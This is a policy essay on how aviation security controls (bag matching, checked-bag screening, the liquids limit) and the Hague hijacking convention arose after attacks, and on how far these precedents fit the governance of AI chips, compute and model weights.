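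The Subcommittee on Aviation's *Implementation of the Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2002) records that the airlines tried unsuccessfully to postpone the January deadline and that the transportation secretary, Norman Mineta, had doubted they could meet it. They met it mainly by matching bags to passengers. Government inspectors watched 147 flights at 14 airports and found five noticeable delays on the first day and none three days later. Mead's *Key Issues Concerning Implementation of the Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2002) called this a significant achievement because airlines had long described matching as impractical. The result also supports the conclusions of the 1997 trial.

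But airlines matched bags only at the start of a journey. If a passenger flew from Washington to Los Angeles through Chicago, nobody checked in Chicago that the passenger boarded the same flight as the bag. About 27 per cent of passengers had a connection. The United States had left out the check that would have mattered most in the bombings of 1985 and 1988. Airlines warned that matching at connections would be a logistical nightmare. Mead, the Department of Transportation's inspector general, saw no evidence that it was impossible and proposed a trial of two to four weeks at selected airports.

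Screening every bag by machine was much harder. At the end of January 2002 the United States had 166 working machines at 52 airports, and the FAA thought it needed over 2,000 more. The only two approved manufacturers could not build them quickly enough. Mead expected the machines to cost $1.9 billion to $2.5 billion, and installation to cost perhaps another $2.3 billion. Many machines would not fit in check-in halls, so airports had to rebuild the conveyor systems behind the halls.

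Congress gave some airports another year, but the United States was soon screening nearly all checked bags with machines or hand-held explosives detectors. In May 2001 Barnett had expected this to take many years and perhaps decades. New money and a legal deadline evidently mattered as much as better technology. ICAO's requirement to screen all checked bags on international flights took effect on 1 January 2006, more than twenty years after Air India 182. Canada had proposed universal screening in 1985 but did not begin it until the requirement took effect.

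Screening machines also changed the purpose of matching bags to passengers, because airlines can let an unaccompanied bag fly once security staff have cleared it. The Prince George Citizen's *Unaccompanied bags still on aircraft 38 years after Air India bombings* reports that bags have flown without their owners in British Columbia, and that Canada keeps its matching rules secret. An unaccompanied bag therefore doesn't prove that security failed, but outsiders cannot check whether anyone examined it properly.

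### Why nearly every alarm is false

Bombs in luggage are so rare that even a very good machine will mostly give false alarms. Suppose airlines carry one billion checked bags in a year, which was the FAA's upper estimate for the United States in 2002. The other figures here are invented:

- ten of the bags contain a bomb;
- the machine gives an alarm for 95 per cent of bombs;
- it also gives an alarm for 10 per cent of harmless bags.

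| Bags | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a bomb | 10 | 9.5 on average |
| Without a bomb | 999,999,990 | about 100,000,000 |

The chance that an alarm means a bomb is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms:

9.5 ÷ 100,000,008.5 ≈ 1 in 10.5 million

A machine that never missed a bomb would barely increase the share of alarms that are real, because it would still give 100 million false alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 per cent would help much more, but even then only about one alarm in a million would be real.

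The machine is still useful, because it lets staff clear 900 million bags and concentrate on the rest. In this example, a bag that sets off no alarm is about 18 times less likely to contain a bomb than an average bag. But staff still have to check the other 100 million, which at two minutes each would take 3.3 million hours of work a year.

Airports therefore screen bags in several stages. Suppose a different test examines every bag that sets off the first alarm, and that it also detects 95 per cent of bombs but gives a false alarm for only 1 per cent of harmless bags. If the two tests' errors are independent, staff have to search about one million bags instead of 100 million. However, the two stages together find only about 90 per cent of bombs, because either test can miss a bomb. Canada's system had five levels at the time of the inquiry.

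False alarms also affect screeners, who may start to treat alarms as routine after seeing thousands of harmless bags set them off. Training and regular tests with simulated threats can reduce this risk.

Whether universal screening is worth its cost also depends on how many attacks there would be without it. *Safer Skies* (2008), a review of research on airport screening, describes an analysis that found universal screening cost-effective only if it reduces the underlying threat enough. A machine that never finds a bomb may still have deterred an attack, but its alarm records would not show this.

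### The plot of August 2006

On the night of 9 August 2006, British police began arresting about two dozen people in and around London. Prosecutors later accused the main suspects of planning to use liquid explosives in drinks bottles to blow up at least seven aircraft flying from Heathrow to North America. Nobody had yet taken a device to an airport. In 2008 a jury convicted three of the men of conspiracy to murder but could not agree on whether they had meant to attack aircraft, and in September 2009 another jury decided that they had.

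Governments had known about the danger of liquid explosives for years. North Korean agents used a liquid explosive when they destroyed Korean Air Flight 858 in 1987, killing 115 people. In December 1994 a small bomb containing liquid explosive killed a passenger on a Philippine Airlines flight, and investigators soon found plans to attack several American airliners. Neither case led to a general limit on liquids in the cabin.

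In 2006, governments responded within hours. On 10 August Britain banned almost all hand luggage. Passengers carried passports, wallets and essential medicines in clear plastic bags, and parents had to taste their babies' milk in front of security staff. The United States banned most liquids and gels from the cabin the same day. Britain allowed small cabin bags again within a week but kept the ban on most liquids.

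A total ban was hard to sustain, so governments looked for an amount that passengers could safely carry. On 26 September the United States allowed small containers in one clear plastic bag. The European Commission adopted a regulation on 4 October, which airports applied from 6 November. The regulation allowed containers of up to 100 millilitres if they all fit in a transparent, resealable one-litre bag, with exceptions for medicines and baby food.

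On 1 December ICAO wrote to its members recommending that they adopt the same limits by 1 March 2007. This was guidance, not a change to Annex 17, so ICAO did not need the usual Council vote and waiting period. Many countries adopted the limits anyway. They had a practical reason to do so, because staff at a European or American hub would confiscate larger bottles that transfer passengers had been allowed to carry from another airport.

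In September 2007 the European Parliament asked the Commission to review the European rule and to repeal it unless further evidence supported it. Members of the Parliament doubted that the added security justified the cost and inconvenience. Critics also complained that the Commission had published only a description for travellers, not the legal text. The Commission published the rules in 2008. In 2009, in a case about a man who had tried to board with tennis rackets, the EU's highest court ruled that an unpublished list of banned items could not bind passengers.

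Since 2006, no one has brought down an airliner with a liquid bomb carried through a checkpoint. That is consistent with the liquids rule working, but such attacks were also extremely rare before it. Police surveillance, not airport screening, stopped the plot that prompted the rule.

### Scanners that can check a bottle

Ordinary checkpoint X-ray machines produce flat images in which objects overlap, and they have trouble distinguishing one liquid from another. Newer machines use computed tomography (CT), as hospitals do to see inside the body. They X-ray the bag from many angles, and a computer combines the results into a three-dimensional image that staff can rotate to look behind an object. Software estimates the density and other properties of each item and compares them with those of known explosives. If the machine can identify a dangerous liquid inside a closed container, the container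 no longer has to be so small.

Getting the scanners approved for larger bottles took longer than airports expected. Several British and European airports lifted the limit in 2023 and 2024, but Britain and the EU temporarily restored it in summer 2024 because of concerns about the scanners' performance. In July 2025 the EU approved an improved version of one widely used scanner to screen containers of up to two litres.

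Shannon Airport in Ireland had to do more than buy CT scanners before it could drop the 100 ml limit on liquids. It installed the scanners in 2021 but dropped the limit only on 7 September 2026, after upgrading them, according to *Shannon airport allows containers up to two litres* (Corry, 2026). *Shannon Airport ends 100ml liquid limit for passenger hand luggage* (Claffey, 2026) likewise attributes the change to improvements in screening. Corry warns passengers that their return airport may have different rules.

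Some European airports with new scanners now allow two-litre containers of liquid, while many others keep the old 100 ml limit, according to Su (2026) in *Valiz hazırlarken dikkat! Uçak yolculuğunda 100 ml kuralı değişiyor*. Switzerland, which applies EU aviation security rules, also has both kinds of airport. Swissinfo's *Zurich Airport eases rules on liquids in hand luggage* (2026) announced that Zurich would allow two-litre containers from 26 June. *Zurich Airport Raises Liquid Limit to 2 Litres from June 26* (Adams, 2026) reports that the airport waited until all 26 of its screening lanes had CT scanners, and that the change applies to passengers who start their journey there.

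In Britain too, the limit depends on the airport. Edinburgh and Birmingham began allowing two-litre containers in July 2025, and Heathrow did so in January 2026 after replacing its scanners. At the start of 2026, the United States still limited containers nationwide to 3.4 ounces (100 ml), even at checkpoints with CT scanners. The Transportation Security Administration had told Congress that, at its funding levels then, it would not finish installing the scanners until about 2042.

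### Why bottles took months and bags took decades

The table compares how long each measure took to reach the date that ICAO set for applying it internationally.

| Measure | Event that prompted it | ICAO's date | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag matching | Air India 182, June 1985 | April 1989 | 3 years 10 months |
| Screening of all checked bags | Air India 182, June 1985 | January 2006 | 20 years 6 months |
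| Limit on liquids | Plot uncovered in August 2006 | March 2007 (recommended) | 7 months |

Equipment explains much of the difference. Security staff could enforce the liquids limit immediately by looking at bottles, but universal baggage screening needed machines that did not work well enough in 1985, and airports later had to rebuild their baggage halls to use them. After the bombing of Air India 182, Canada ordered staff to search every checked bag on international flights by hand, and the delays cost airlines an estimated C$10,000 to C$18,000 an hour for a large aircraft. The government soon accepted that the hand searches could not continue. The number of deaths cannot explain the difference, since the Air India bombing killed 329 people and the 2006 plot killed nobody.

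Equipment explains the delay in matching bags less well. American airlines resisted matching for more than a decade, then introduced it on domestic flights within 60 days once Congress required it. They would have had to pay for it and take the blame for late departures, while much of the burden of the liquids rule fell on passengers, who queued longer and threw away their drinks. Airlines and airports also lost money in 2006, especially from cancelled flights and lost duty-free sales, but a 100 ml limit was much better for them than the total ban it replaced.

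Governments also had more power to act in 2006 than in 1985. After September 11, the EU gave itself authority over airport security, so one regulation could cover all its members, and the United States created an agency to run the checkpoints. In 1985, the FAA could give orders to American airlines, but private companies did most of the screening.

Finally, the 2006 plot threatened flights between Britain and North America, and governments on both sides of the Atlantic treated it as an attack on their own countries. By contrast, the security chiefs of American airlines did not attend the emergency meeting that IATA held five days after the Air India bombing. Wallis thought they saw the bombing as a foreign incident and were more concerned about a TWA aircraft that hijackers had seized earlier that month. This is only his interpretation, but it fits the Government of Canada report's finding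 that governments did much more about checked bags after Lockerbie than after Air India, although both bombs had got aboard in much the same way.

The liquids rule spread much faster than it is ending. Al Bayan's *مؤامرة 2006 تتحكم في حقيبتك.. هل ينتهي كابوس الـ100 مل في المطارات؟* (2026) describes it as receding only gradually after almost two decades. Governments could impose the limit without new machines, but they need them to lift it safely. The EU had originally planned to allow larger bottles from April 2013.

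## Why did Cold War rivals agree, and when do attacks lead to binding controls?

The United States and the Soviet Union both voted for the Hague Convention in December 1970. Several things may have helped the Cold War rivals agree. Both had aircraft to protect, and pilots and airlines were demanding action. The convention applied regardless of hijackers' motives, lawyers had drafted it in a technical agency, and it required little of governments. A good explanation also has to account for why governments failed to agree in 1972 on a general treaty against terrorism and in 1973 on sanctions against countries that sheltered hijackers.

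### The Soviet hijackings of 1970

On 15 October 1970, Pranas Brazinskas and his son Algirdas hijacked a Soviet airliner to Trabzon in Turkey. The Press' *Soviet Plane Hijacked* (1970) quotes the Soviet news agency Tass as saying that a stewardess died trying to keep them away from the pilot's cabin. Twelve days later, two students took a five-seat aircraft to Sinop, also in Turkey. Station HYPO's *November 7 1982 Three Soviet Citizens Sunday Hijacked a Russian Jetliner* (2025) reports that Turkey refused to extradite the father and son. Turkey gave the students asylum but also sentenced them to 10 and 13 years in prison, a combination that the Hague Convention would soon permit.

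The Soviet government also wanted to stop its own citizens from leaving. In December 1970 a Leningrad court tried eleven people, nine of them Jewish, for plotting to seize a small aircraft and fly it to Sweden. Eduard Kuznetsov, one of the two defendants sentenced to death, said in court, "I wished only to live in Israel" (Chronicle of Current Events' *Hijackers”‘ Trial, Dec ’70*). Soviet authorities at first answered foreign protests by saying the sentences were consistent with UN resolutions against hijacking (Poulantzas's *The Hague Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*).

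These cases help explain why the Soviet Union argued for compulsory extradition at The Hague. But it had been willing to condemn hijacking before the Trabzon case. On 9 September, three days after the Dawson's Field hijackings began, it let UN *Security Council resolution 286 (1970)* pass without a vote.

Other governments suffered hijackings and still opposed the treaty. On 31 August 1970, three men hijacked an Air Algérie aircraft to Dubrovnik. They asked for asylum, but Yugoslavia sent them back, and an Algerian court sentenced two of them to twelve years in prison and the third to six. That December, Algeria still voted against the duty to extradite or prosecute hijackers. Cuba's UN delegate complained that hijackers had taken 33 Cuban aircraft and 264 vessels abroad, yet Cuba stayed outside the convention for three decades. Hijackings at home probably made Moscow keener on a treaty,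 but such hijackings did not make every government want one.

### A crime whatever the motive

A month before the Hague conference, governments in the UN General Assembly's Legal Committee had avoided an argument about political violence by changing the wording of a resolution on hijacking. The General Assembly's *Aerial Hijacking or Interference with Civil Air Travel* (1970) records the changes. The first draft condemned all hijacking "irrespective of the pretext or motive". Tanzania wanted to delete those words, and Lebanon suggested "without exception" instead. The sponsors settled on "without exception whatsoever", and the committee approved the resolution by 99 votes to none, with ten abstentions.

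The new wording covered the same hijackings, but governments that sympathised with armed movements no longer had to say that motives were irrelevant. The committee also recorded that the resolution would not affect states' rights and duties towards refugees. The phrase "without exception whatsoever" then appeared in Article 7 of the Hague Convention.

The United States, the Soviet Union and their main European allies all voted in favour. Seven Arab states, Cuba, Guinea and Mali abstained. By late 1970, then, the main dispute over hijacking was no longer between East and West.

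Two years later, a Soviet delegate, Kolesnik, said that the punishment of such crimes did not depend on their motives, and recommended the Hague Convention's approach for future treaties (UN General Assembly, *Measures to prevent international terrorism which endangers or takes innocent human lives*). In the same speech, he insisted on a moral and political distinction between terrorism and peoples' struggles for freedom. Moscow could hold both views about hijacking because a ban on seizing airliners did not restrict most methods of guerrilla warfare.

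### Cheap duties and a technical agency

Article 7 of the convention also let each state keep hijackers it did not want to return, as long as it submitted their cases to its prosecutors. Poulantzas found that governments had seldom extradited hijackers who asked for asylum, and when they did, it was mostly to friendly states with similar politics. A treaty that made the United States and the Soviet Union return each other's refugees would have had little chance of being adopted.

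The convention was ready so soon after Dawson's Field partly because ICAO's Legal Committee had already produced a draft. In October 1970, the British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that changing the arrangements for the December conference would probably be impossible (Hansard, 1970).

But politics still affected negotiations within a technical agency. That autumn the United States asked ICAO's Council for sanctions against states that held passengers for blackmail, or failed to extradite or prosecute the hijackers responsible. In *Briefing Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Stevenson)*, Stevenson understood that France and West Germany opposed this because of their relations with the Near East. Both were American allies, and both supported the Hague Convention a few weeks later. Both measures addressed hijacking through ICAO, but sanctions would have been politically harder for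 these governments than a duty to submit cases to prosecutors.

### The pilots' stoppage

Pilots had threatened to strike more than a year before the convention. In August 1969 hijackers took a TWA airliner to Damascus, where Syria detained two Israeli passengers. JTA's *Pilots Associations Agree to 24 Hour Strike if UN Does Not Act* reports that 51 of the 52 members of the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations agreed to stop work for a day unless the Security Council acted. They wanted every country to make hijacking a crime, and they wanted sanctions against countries that did not return passengers and punish hijackers. ICAO was already working on a treaty, so the threat may have added urgency but did not start the negotiations.

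Airlines and insurers had money at stake too. The London market had insured the TWA aircraft destroyed at Dawson's Field for about $9 million, and Pan American sued its insurers and the American government for $24 million over the 747 blown up in Cairo. Poulantzas thought that pilots, airlines and insurers had roused public opinion against hijackers.

In November 1971, American pilots took a gentler approach and invited UN delegates from more than 80 countries on a Boeing 747 flight from New York to Montreal. The delegates met 35 airline crew members who had been through hijackings. According to Pelsser's *Hijacked Pilots Urge UN Action*, all the politicians on board promised that their countries would act immediately. The Hague Convention had taken effect three weeks earlier with barely more than the ten ratifications it needed, so the pilots were now trying to persuade more countries to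 join.

The following year, in a telegram that the United Nations circulated, the federation demanded that the Security Council meet by 16 June 1972 to consider "enforcement measures against States offering sanctuary". It carried out its threat to strike on 19 June. JTA's *Pilots Strike Against Air Piracy; Israel's Air Traffic Suspended for a Day* lists El Al, Air France, Lufthansa and Air Canada among the grounded airlines. TWA and the Arab airlines did not take part. Cairo radio called the strike an "imperialist, Zionist maneuver".

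The next day, the UN Security Council's *Decision of the Security Council on hijacking* (1972) called on all members to take appropriate measures to deter and prevent hijacking. The pilots got a quick response, but not the enforcement they wanted. ICAO also resumed work on sanctions that June, but the talks failed at Rome in 1973. The stoppage cannot explain the Hague Convention, which had already been in force for eight months. The episode suggests that pressure from pilots could get a subject onto the agenda more easily than it could make governments accept expensive duties.

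### General treaties that failed

After the attack on the Munich Olympics in September 1972, in which eleven Israeli athletes died, the United States proposed a general convention against terrorism. *Memorandum From Fernando Rondon and Richard Kennedy*, written by two White House staff members, describes a plan to make states punish or extradite people who committed crimes such as murder and kidnapping outside their own country. To be covered, an attack also had to take place outside the state it was aimed at, as at Munich, or harm foreigners within that state. The two gave the plan a "50-50 chance".

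Canada's delegate told the Legal Committee that the draft was based on the aviation conventions, according to the UN General Assembly record. But the proposal failed, and the committee instead voted 76 to 34, with 16 abstentions, for a study of terrorism's root causes (JTA's *Tekoah*). Secretary of State Rogers called the result "disappointingly weak" in a report summarised in the US State Department's *The Olympic Attack and the Anti-Terrorism Initiatives, September−December 1972*.

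The same legal formula had much wider consequences when governments applied it to murder and kidnapping. TIME reported that Arab governments feared the convention would target them and that African governments feared it would hinder independence movements. The American draft was meant to exclude wars of liberation fought within a single country. But Guinea's delegate pointed out that Portugal was already calling such movements in its African colonies terrorist, so African governments had reason to doubt that exemption.

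Better relations between the superpowers did not save the proposal. That December, UN Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim told the American ambassador that the Assembly's session had been dull largely because of détente, the easing of Cold War tension (US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* (1972)). But he was disappointed that his terrorism initiative had achieved so little.

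Governments still disagree about how to distinguish terrorism from liberation struggles. The UN General Assembly (1987) debated a proposal for a conference to differentiate the two. India proposed a comprehensive convention on terrorism in 1996, but it remains unfinished. In a 2012 debate summarised by the United Nations, Cuba's delegate still insisted that any general convention must distinguish terrorism from self-determination. Meanwhile, governments have completed narrower UN treaties on attacks against diplomats, terrorist bombings and nuclear terrorism.

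The best explanation for the 1970 agreement is therefore that the convention covered a narrow crime and required little of states. The proposed sanctions were too burdensome, and the general convention was too broad. Hijackings of Soviet aircraft gave Moscow its own reason to join, while ICAO's draft and the pilots' campaign mainly affected the timing.

### Comparing attacks and controls

A treaty that punishes hijackers demands little of anyone else, but a technical control changes what lawful businesses and travellers may do. The table compares five attempts to introduce such controls with the attempt to punish havens for hijackers. "Earlier proposal" means governments had a specific plan before the attack that revived the issue. The cost entries are rough because the measures affected different people in different ways.

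| Case | Producers or others to regulate | Cost to lawful users | Organised opposition | Ready technical fix | Earlier proposal | Place to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic explosives | Few producer states | Probably low | Little | Yes | No | Factories | Binding treaty |
| Black and smokeless powder | Many shops, besides manufacturers | Moderate | Strong | Not fully tested | Yes | Shops, but most kept no records | No taggant rule |
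| Fertiliser in the United States | Many sellers | High for an additive, lower for sales checks | Little against weak sales checks | No for an additive, yes for sales checks | No | Shops | 2007 law, still not operating |
| Checked bags | Many airlines and airports | Low for matching, high for screening | Strong in the United States | Yes for matching, no for screening | No | Airports | Binding rules, after long delays |
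| Liquids | Many airports | Low for airlines, inconvenient for passengers | Little at first | Yes | No | Checkpoints | Binding EU and US rules within months |
| Enforcement against havens | Few governments | High for some airlines | Strong | Not applicable | Yes | No agreed judge | Political declaration |

Whenever a technical control became binding and took effect, a working method existed and officials had a place to check that people used it. Both were missing for gunpowder. For checked bags, the dates of the rules follow the technology fairly closely, since bags could be matched to passengers long before they could all be screened.

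These two conditions make a control possible but do not guarantee it. Sales checks on fertiliser met both. The European Union has put the checks into effect, but the United States still has not.

Organised opposition seems to matter more than total cost in determining whether attacks lead to binding controls. American airlines resisted cheap bag matching for more than a decade, but Congress required far more expensive screening within months of September 11. A group with good access to legislators could block or delay a measure it would have to pay for, but a severe enough attack could overcome its opposition.

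The number of parties to be controlled is only a partial guide to whether binding controls will follow. Having few producer states made the plastic explosives convention easier to design, because negotiators could require five of them to join before it took effect. But governments also regulated many airlines and airports, which already needed their permission to operate. The countries that sheltered hijackers were few but hard to control, because they were sovereign states that no regulator could license.

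Success did not require an earlier proposal either. The Hague Convention had a draft before Dawson's Field, but there was no draft treaty on plastic explosives before Lockerbie and no general limit on liquids before August 2006. By contrast, Congress had considered taggants for gunpowder in 1980, and the United States had been proposing sanctions against havens since 1970. A draft can save time once governments are willing to act, but it does not remove the objections that stopped them before.

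### Did the attacks cause the controls?

During the 1972 debate, Tanzania's delegate, Joseph Warioba, disputed the value of making treaties after attacks. He said that governments called for action while emotions were high, which could lead to poor results, and that each time a treaty closed one route, attackers found another. The Hague Convention had widened the Tokyo Convention's rules, and within a year the Montreal Convention had widened them again.

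Warioba's main example was a League of Nations convention against terrorism, prompted by the 1934 assassinations of King Alexander of Yugoslavia and the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou. Governments signed it in 1937, but it never entered into force, so it never became binding. Warioba thought governments had lost interest once emotions subsided. Canada's delegate attributed the failure to the outbreak of the Second World War and to a linked plan for an international criminal court that governments were not ready to accept.

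Warioba was less convincing in describing the Hague Convention as another treaty made in the heat of the moment, since a draft existed before the attacks of September 1970. The early draft also weakens the claim that a single attack produces a treaty. In *International Law: A Discipline of Crisis* (2002), the international lawyer Hilary Charlesworth argued more broadly that lawyers who concentrate on crises tend to miss the larger picture. In this field, that could mean crediting a famous bombing for years of work by engineers and legal committees.

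Six cases are also far too few to separate the effects of the six conditions. Even if each condition were a simple yes or no, there would be 64 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six. The cases are not independent either, because Lockerbie influenced the rules on both plastic explosives and checked bags. The decisions came from different bodies, including Congress, ICAO and the European Commission, which face different pressures.

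The choice of cases may also create part of the pattern. All six are well known, so anyone scoring them already knows how they ended and may call a fix "ready" because governments adopted it. The set leaves out attacks that nobody tried to answer with a new rule, and controls that governments introduced without an attack. A fairer test would include every serious attack on aviation over several decades and have researchers score the conditions before they knew what governments did next.

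## How well do these precedents fit AI chips and model weights?

Developers train an AI model by performing an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that anyone with enough chips can use to run the model.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model by sending requests over the internet. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) defines open-weight models as those that other people can download, run and adapt without depending on the developer afterwards.

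Regulators have concentrated on compute. Ansari (2026) gives three reasons in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: outsiders can detect large training runs because the runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and regulators can count calculations. None of these reasons applies to published weights.

### Five features compared

Marking suited plastic explosives because few states made them, manufacturers could add the marking agent at the factory, lawful users lost little, governments had places to check for the agent, and unmarked stock would eventually run out. The table applies these features to AI. Its entries are judgements based on the comparison with explosives, not ratings from any one study.

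| Feature | Advanced chips | Rented cloud computing | Closed weights | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few makers | Yes | Fairly few large providers | Yes, for the best models | Few original developers, but very many copies |
| Change at the source | Yes, for new chips | Yes, in the provider's systems | Yes, even after launch | Only before release |
| Little loss to lawful users | Probably for location checks, not for export bans | Probably, with some loss of privacy | Depends on the restriction | Not if governments ban release |
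| Place to check | Data centres, if inspectors can find them | The provider | The developer | None after download |
| Old stock runs out | Slowly | Provider can end access | Developer can end access, unless someone steals the weights | No |

Chips are the closest match to explosives. Rented computing is in one respect easier to control than explosives, because a provider can cut off a customer, whereas a manufacturer can't take back explosives it has sold. It is also concentrated in a few places. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China about 15 per cent.

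### How many chips are smugglers moving?

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips to China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

That figure is uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that it matters a great deal whether the hidden share is 50 or 90 per cent. Suppose investigators know of 50,000 smuggled chips. The total is 100,000 if half of all smuggling is hidden, and 500,000 if 90 per cent is.

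Large-scale smuggling almost certainly happens. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through third countries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has a commercial interest in playing the problem down, but he told senators on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

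A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity to divert it. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments.

The comparison with explosives shows a weakness of export controls. A marked explosive still gives off its detection agent after someone steals it or sells it illegally, but nothing about an ordinary AI chip alerts the authorities after it is smuggled, and it works just as well. Location checks are an attempt to make diverted chips detectable.

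### Checking where a chip is

The most promising method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow response proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

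Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET compared signal timing with inspections in person, by post and by video, with inventory software, and with other ways of locating a chip electronically. Only signal timing and physical inspections met all four of their criteria, which were verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. In all of the more than 10 million scenarios they simulated, signal timing detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. Feldgoise still thinks timing has serious limitations and recommends following up suspicious results with inspections. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that software-only timing is feasible in the near term and relatively cheap.

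Critics object that a chip's location means little by itself. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Bag matching didn't show what was in a bag either, but it would have caught the suitcase on Air India Flight 182. A location check could likewise show that a chip had left its approved data centre.

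Congress is considering a requirement of this kind in the Chip Security Act. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be signal timing, periodic inspections or another approved method, much as the 1991 convention lets manufacturers choose among detection agents. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a company could move chips before inspectors arrive. ICAO's audits have a similar weakness because ICAO schedules them months ahead.

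Opposition from industry also has precedents in aviation. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A trial could settle whether chip tracking is feasible, as a two-week trial did for bag matching in 1997.

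Nvidia has since moved some way towards Foster's position. Its chief executive told the Senate that the company had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

On the day of that hearing, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the three measures would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not passed the package by 4 December.

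A location check would probably burden lawful users far less than a sales ban, though it might have a commercial cost. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether foreign customers would still trust American technology with such controls built in.

### Checking what chips are doing

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. For scale, imagine 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second:

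10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The United States also had a reporting rule for large training runs, until President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. Ansari points out that these rules relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. The convention on plastic explosives also relies on self-reporting.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. If better methods halve the calculations needed, a developer could train an equally capable model with 5 × 10²⁴ calculations and stay below the EU's limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), proposes a panel of experts that would regularly revise such limits. The system for amending the list of detection agents is similar, but it fell into disuse after 2005, so an AI panel would need the power to change limits and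 a duty to keep meeting.

Several other methods could show what customers do with chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, including external devices that monitor chips and programmes that protect whistleblowers. The table combines some of these checks with Ansari's assessments of hardware controls.

| Method | What it could reveal | Maturity |
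|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How much computing a customer rents | Available now, one provider at a time |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Near-term, but needs coordination among providers |
| Analysis of power and network use | Whether a customer is training a model | 95% accurate in cooperative tests; unproven against deception |
| Meters built into chips | How many calculations a chip has done | Needs research; no working prototype |
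| External monitoring devices | Whether chips are doing what their operator declared | Many parts not yet built or fully tested |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Undeclared projects | Ready, but of uncertain reliability |

The methods an international treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. During those five and a half to eight years, more countries may learn to make advanced chips. Some external devices, however, could work with existing chips.

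### Copies that nobody can use up

Explosives are used up when they detonate, so an army can use up its unmarked stock in training. The 1991 convention could therefore set deadlines of three and fifteen years for getting rid of existing unmarked explosives. Running a model does not use up its weights, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. If a developer withdraws a model from its website, people who have already downloaded it can keep using it and pass it on. A government could order them to delete their copies, but it would have no reliable way to find every copy.

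Many copies and variants of models already exist. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. People can run smaller ones on ordinary computers, where no cloud provider can see what they do. They can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply, and the UK AI Security Institute has found current protections against such tampering insufficient. Gomes adds that closed models share this weakness when developers let customers retrain them, so banning downloads would not remove the weakness.

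Any control on downloadable weights has to work before release, for example by requiring safety tests. Governments could not correct a mistake after release as they can with the marking of explosives, where a higher minimum for one detection agent applied to every new block. A developer can publish a safer version, but users don't have to switch to it.

Governments also have little time to prepare for each new level of capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models' scores on a common set of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. ICAO's recommended limit on liquids, the fastest international measure described earlier, took about seven months to reach its starting date. If dangerous abilities spread as quickly as benchmark scores,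 a similar process that began when a closed model first showed such an ability would finish after a downloadable model had it too.

This measure is rough because the gap in one dangerous skill may be longer or shorter than the gap in overall scores. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same score earlier with private models. Governments that tested those models would have more warning. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), written by a supporter of open models, gives an average gap of about four months.

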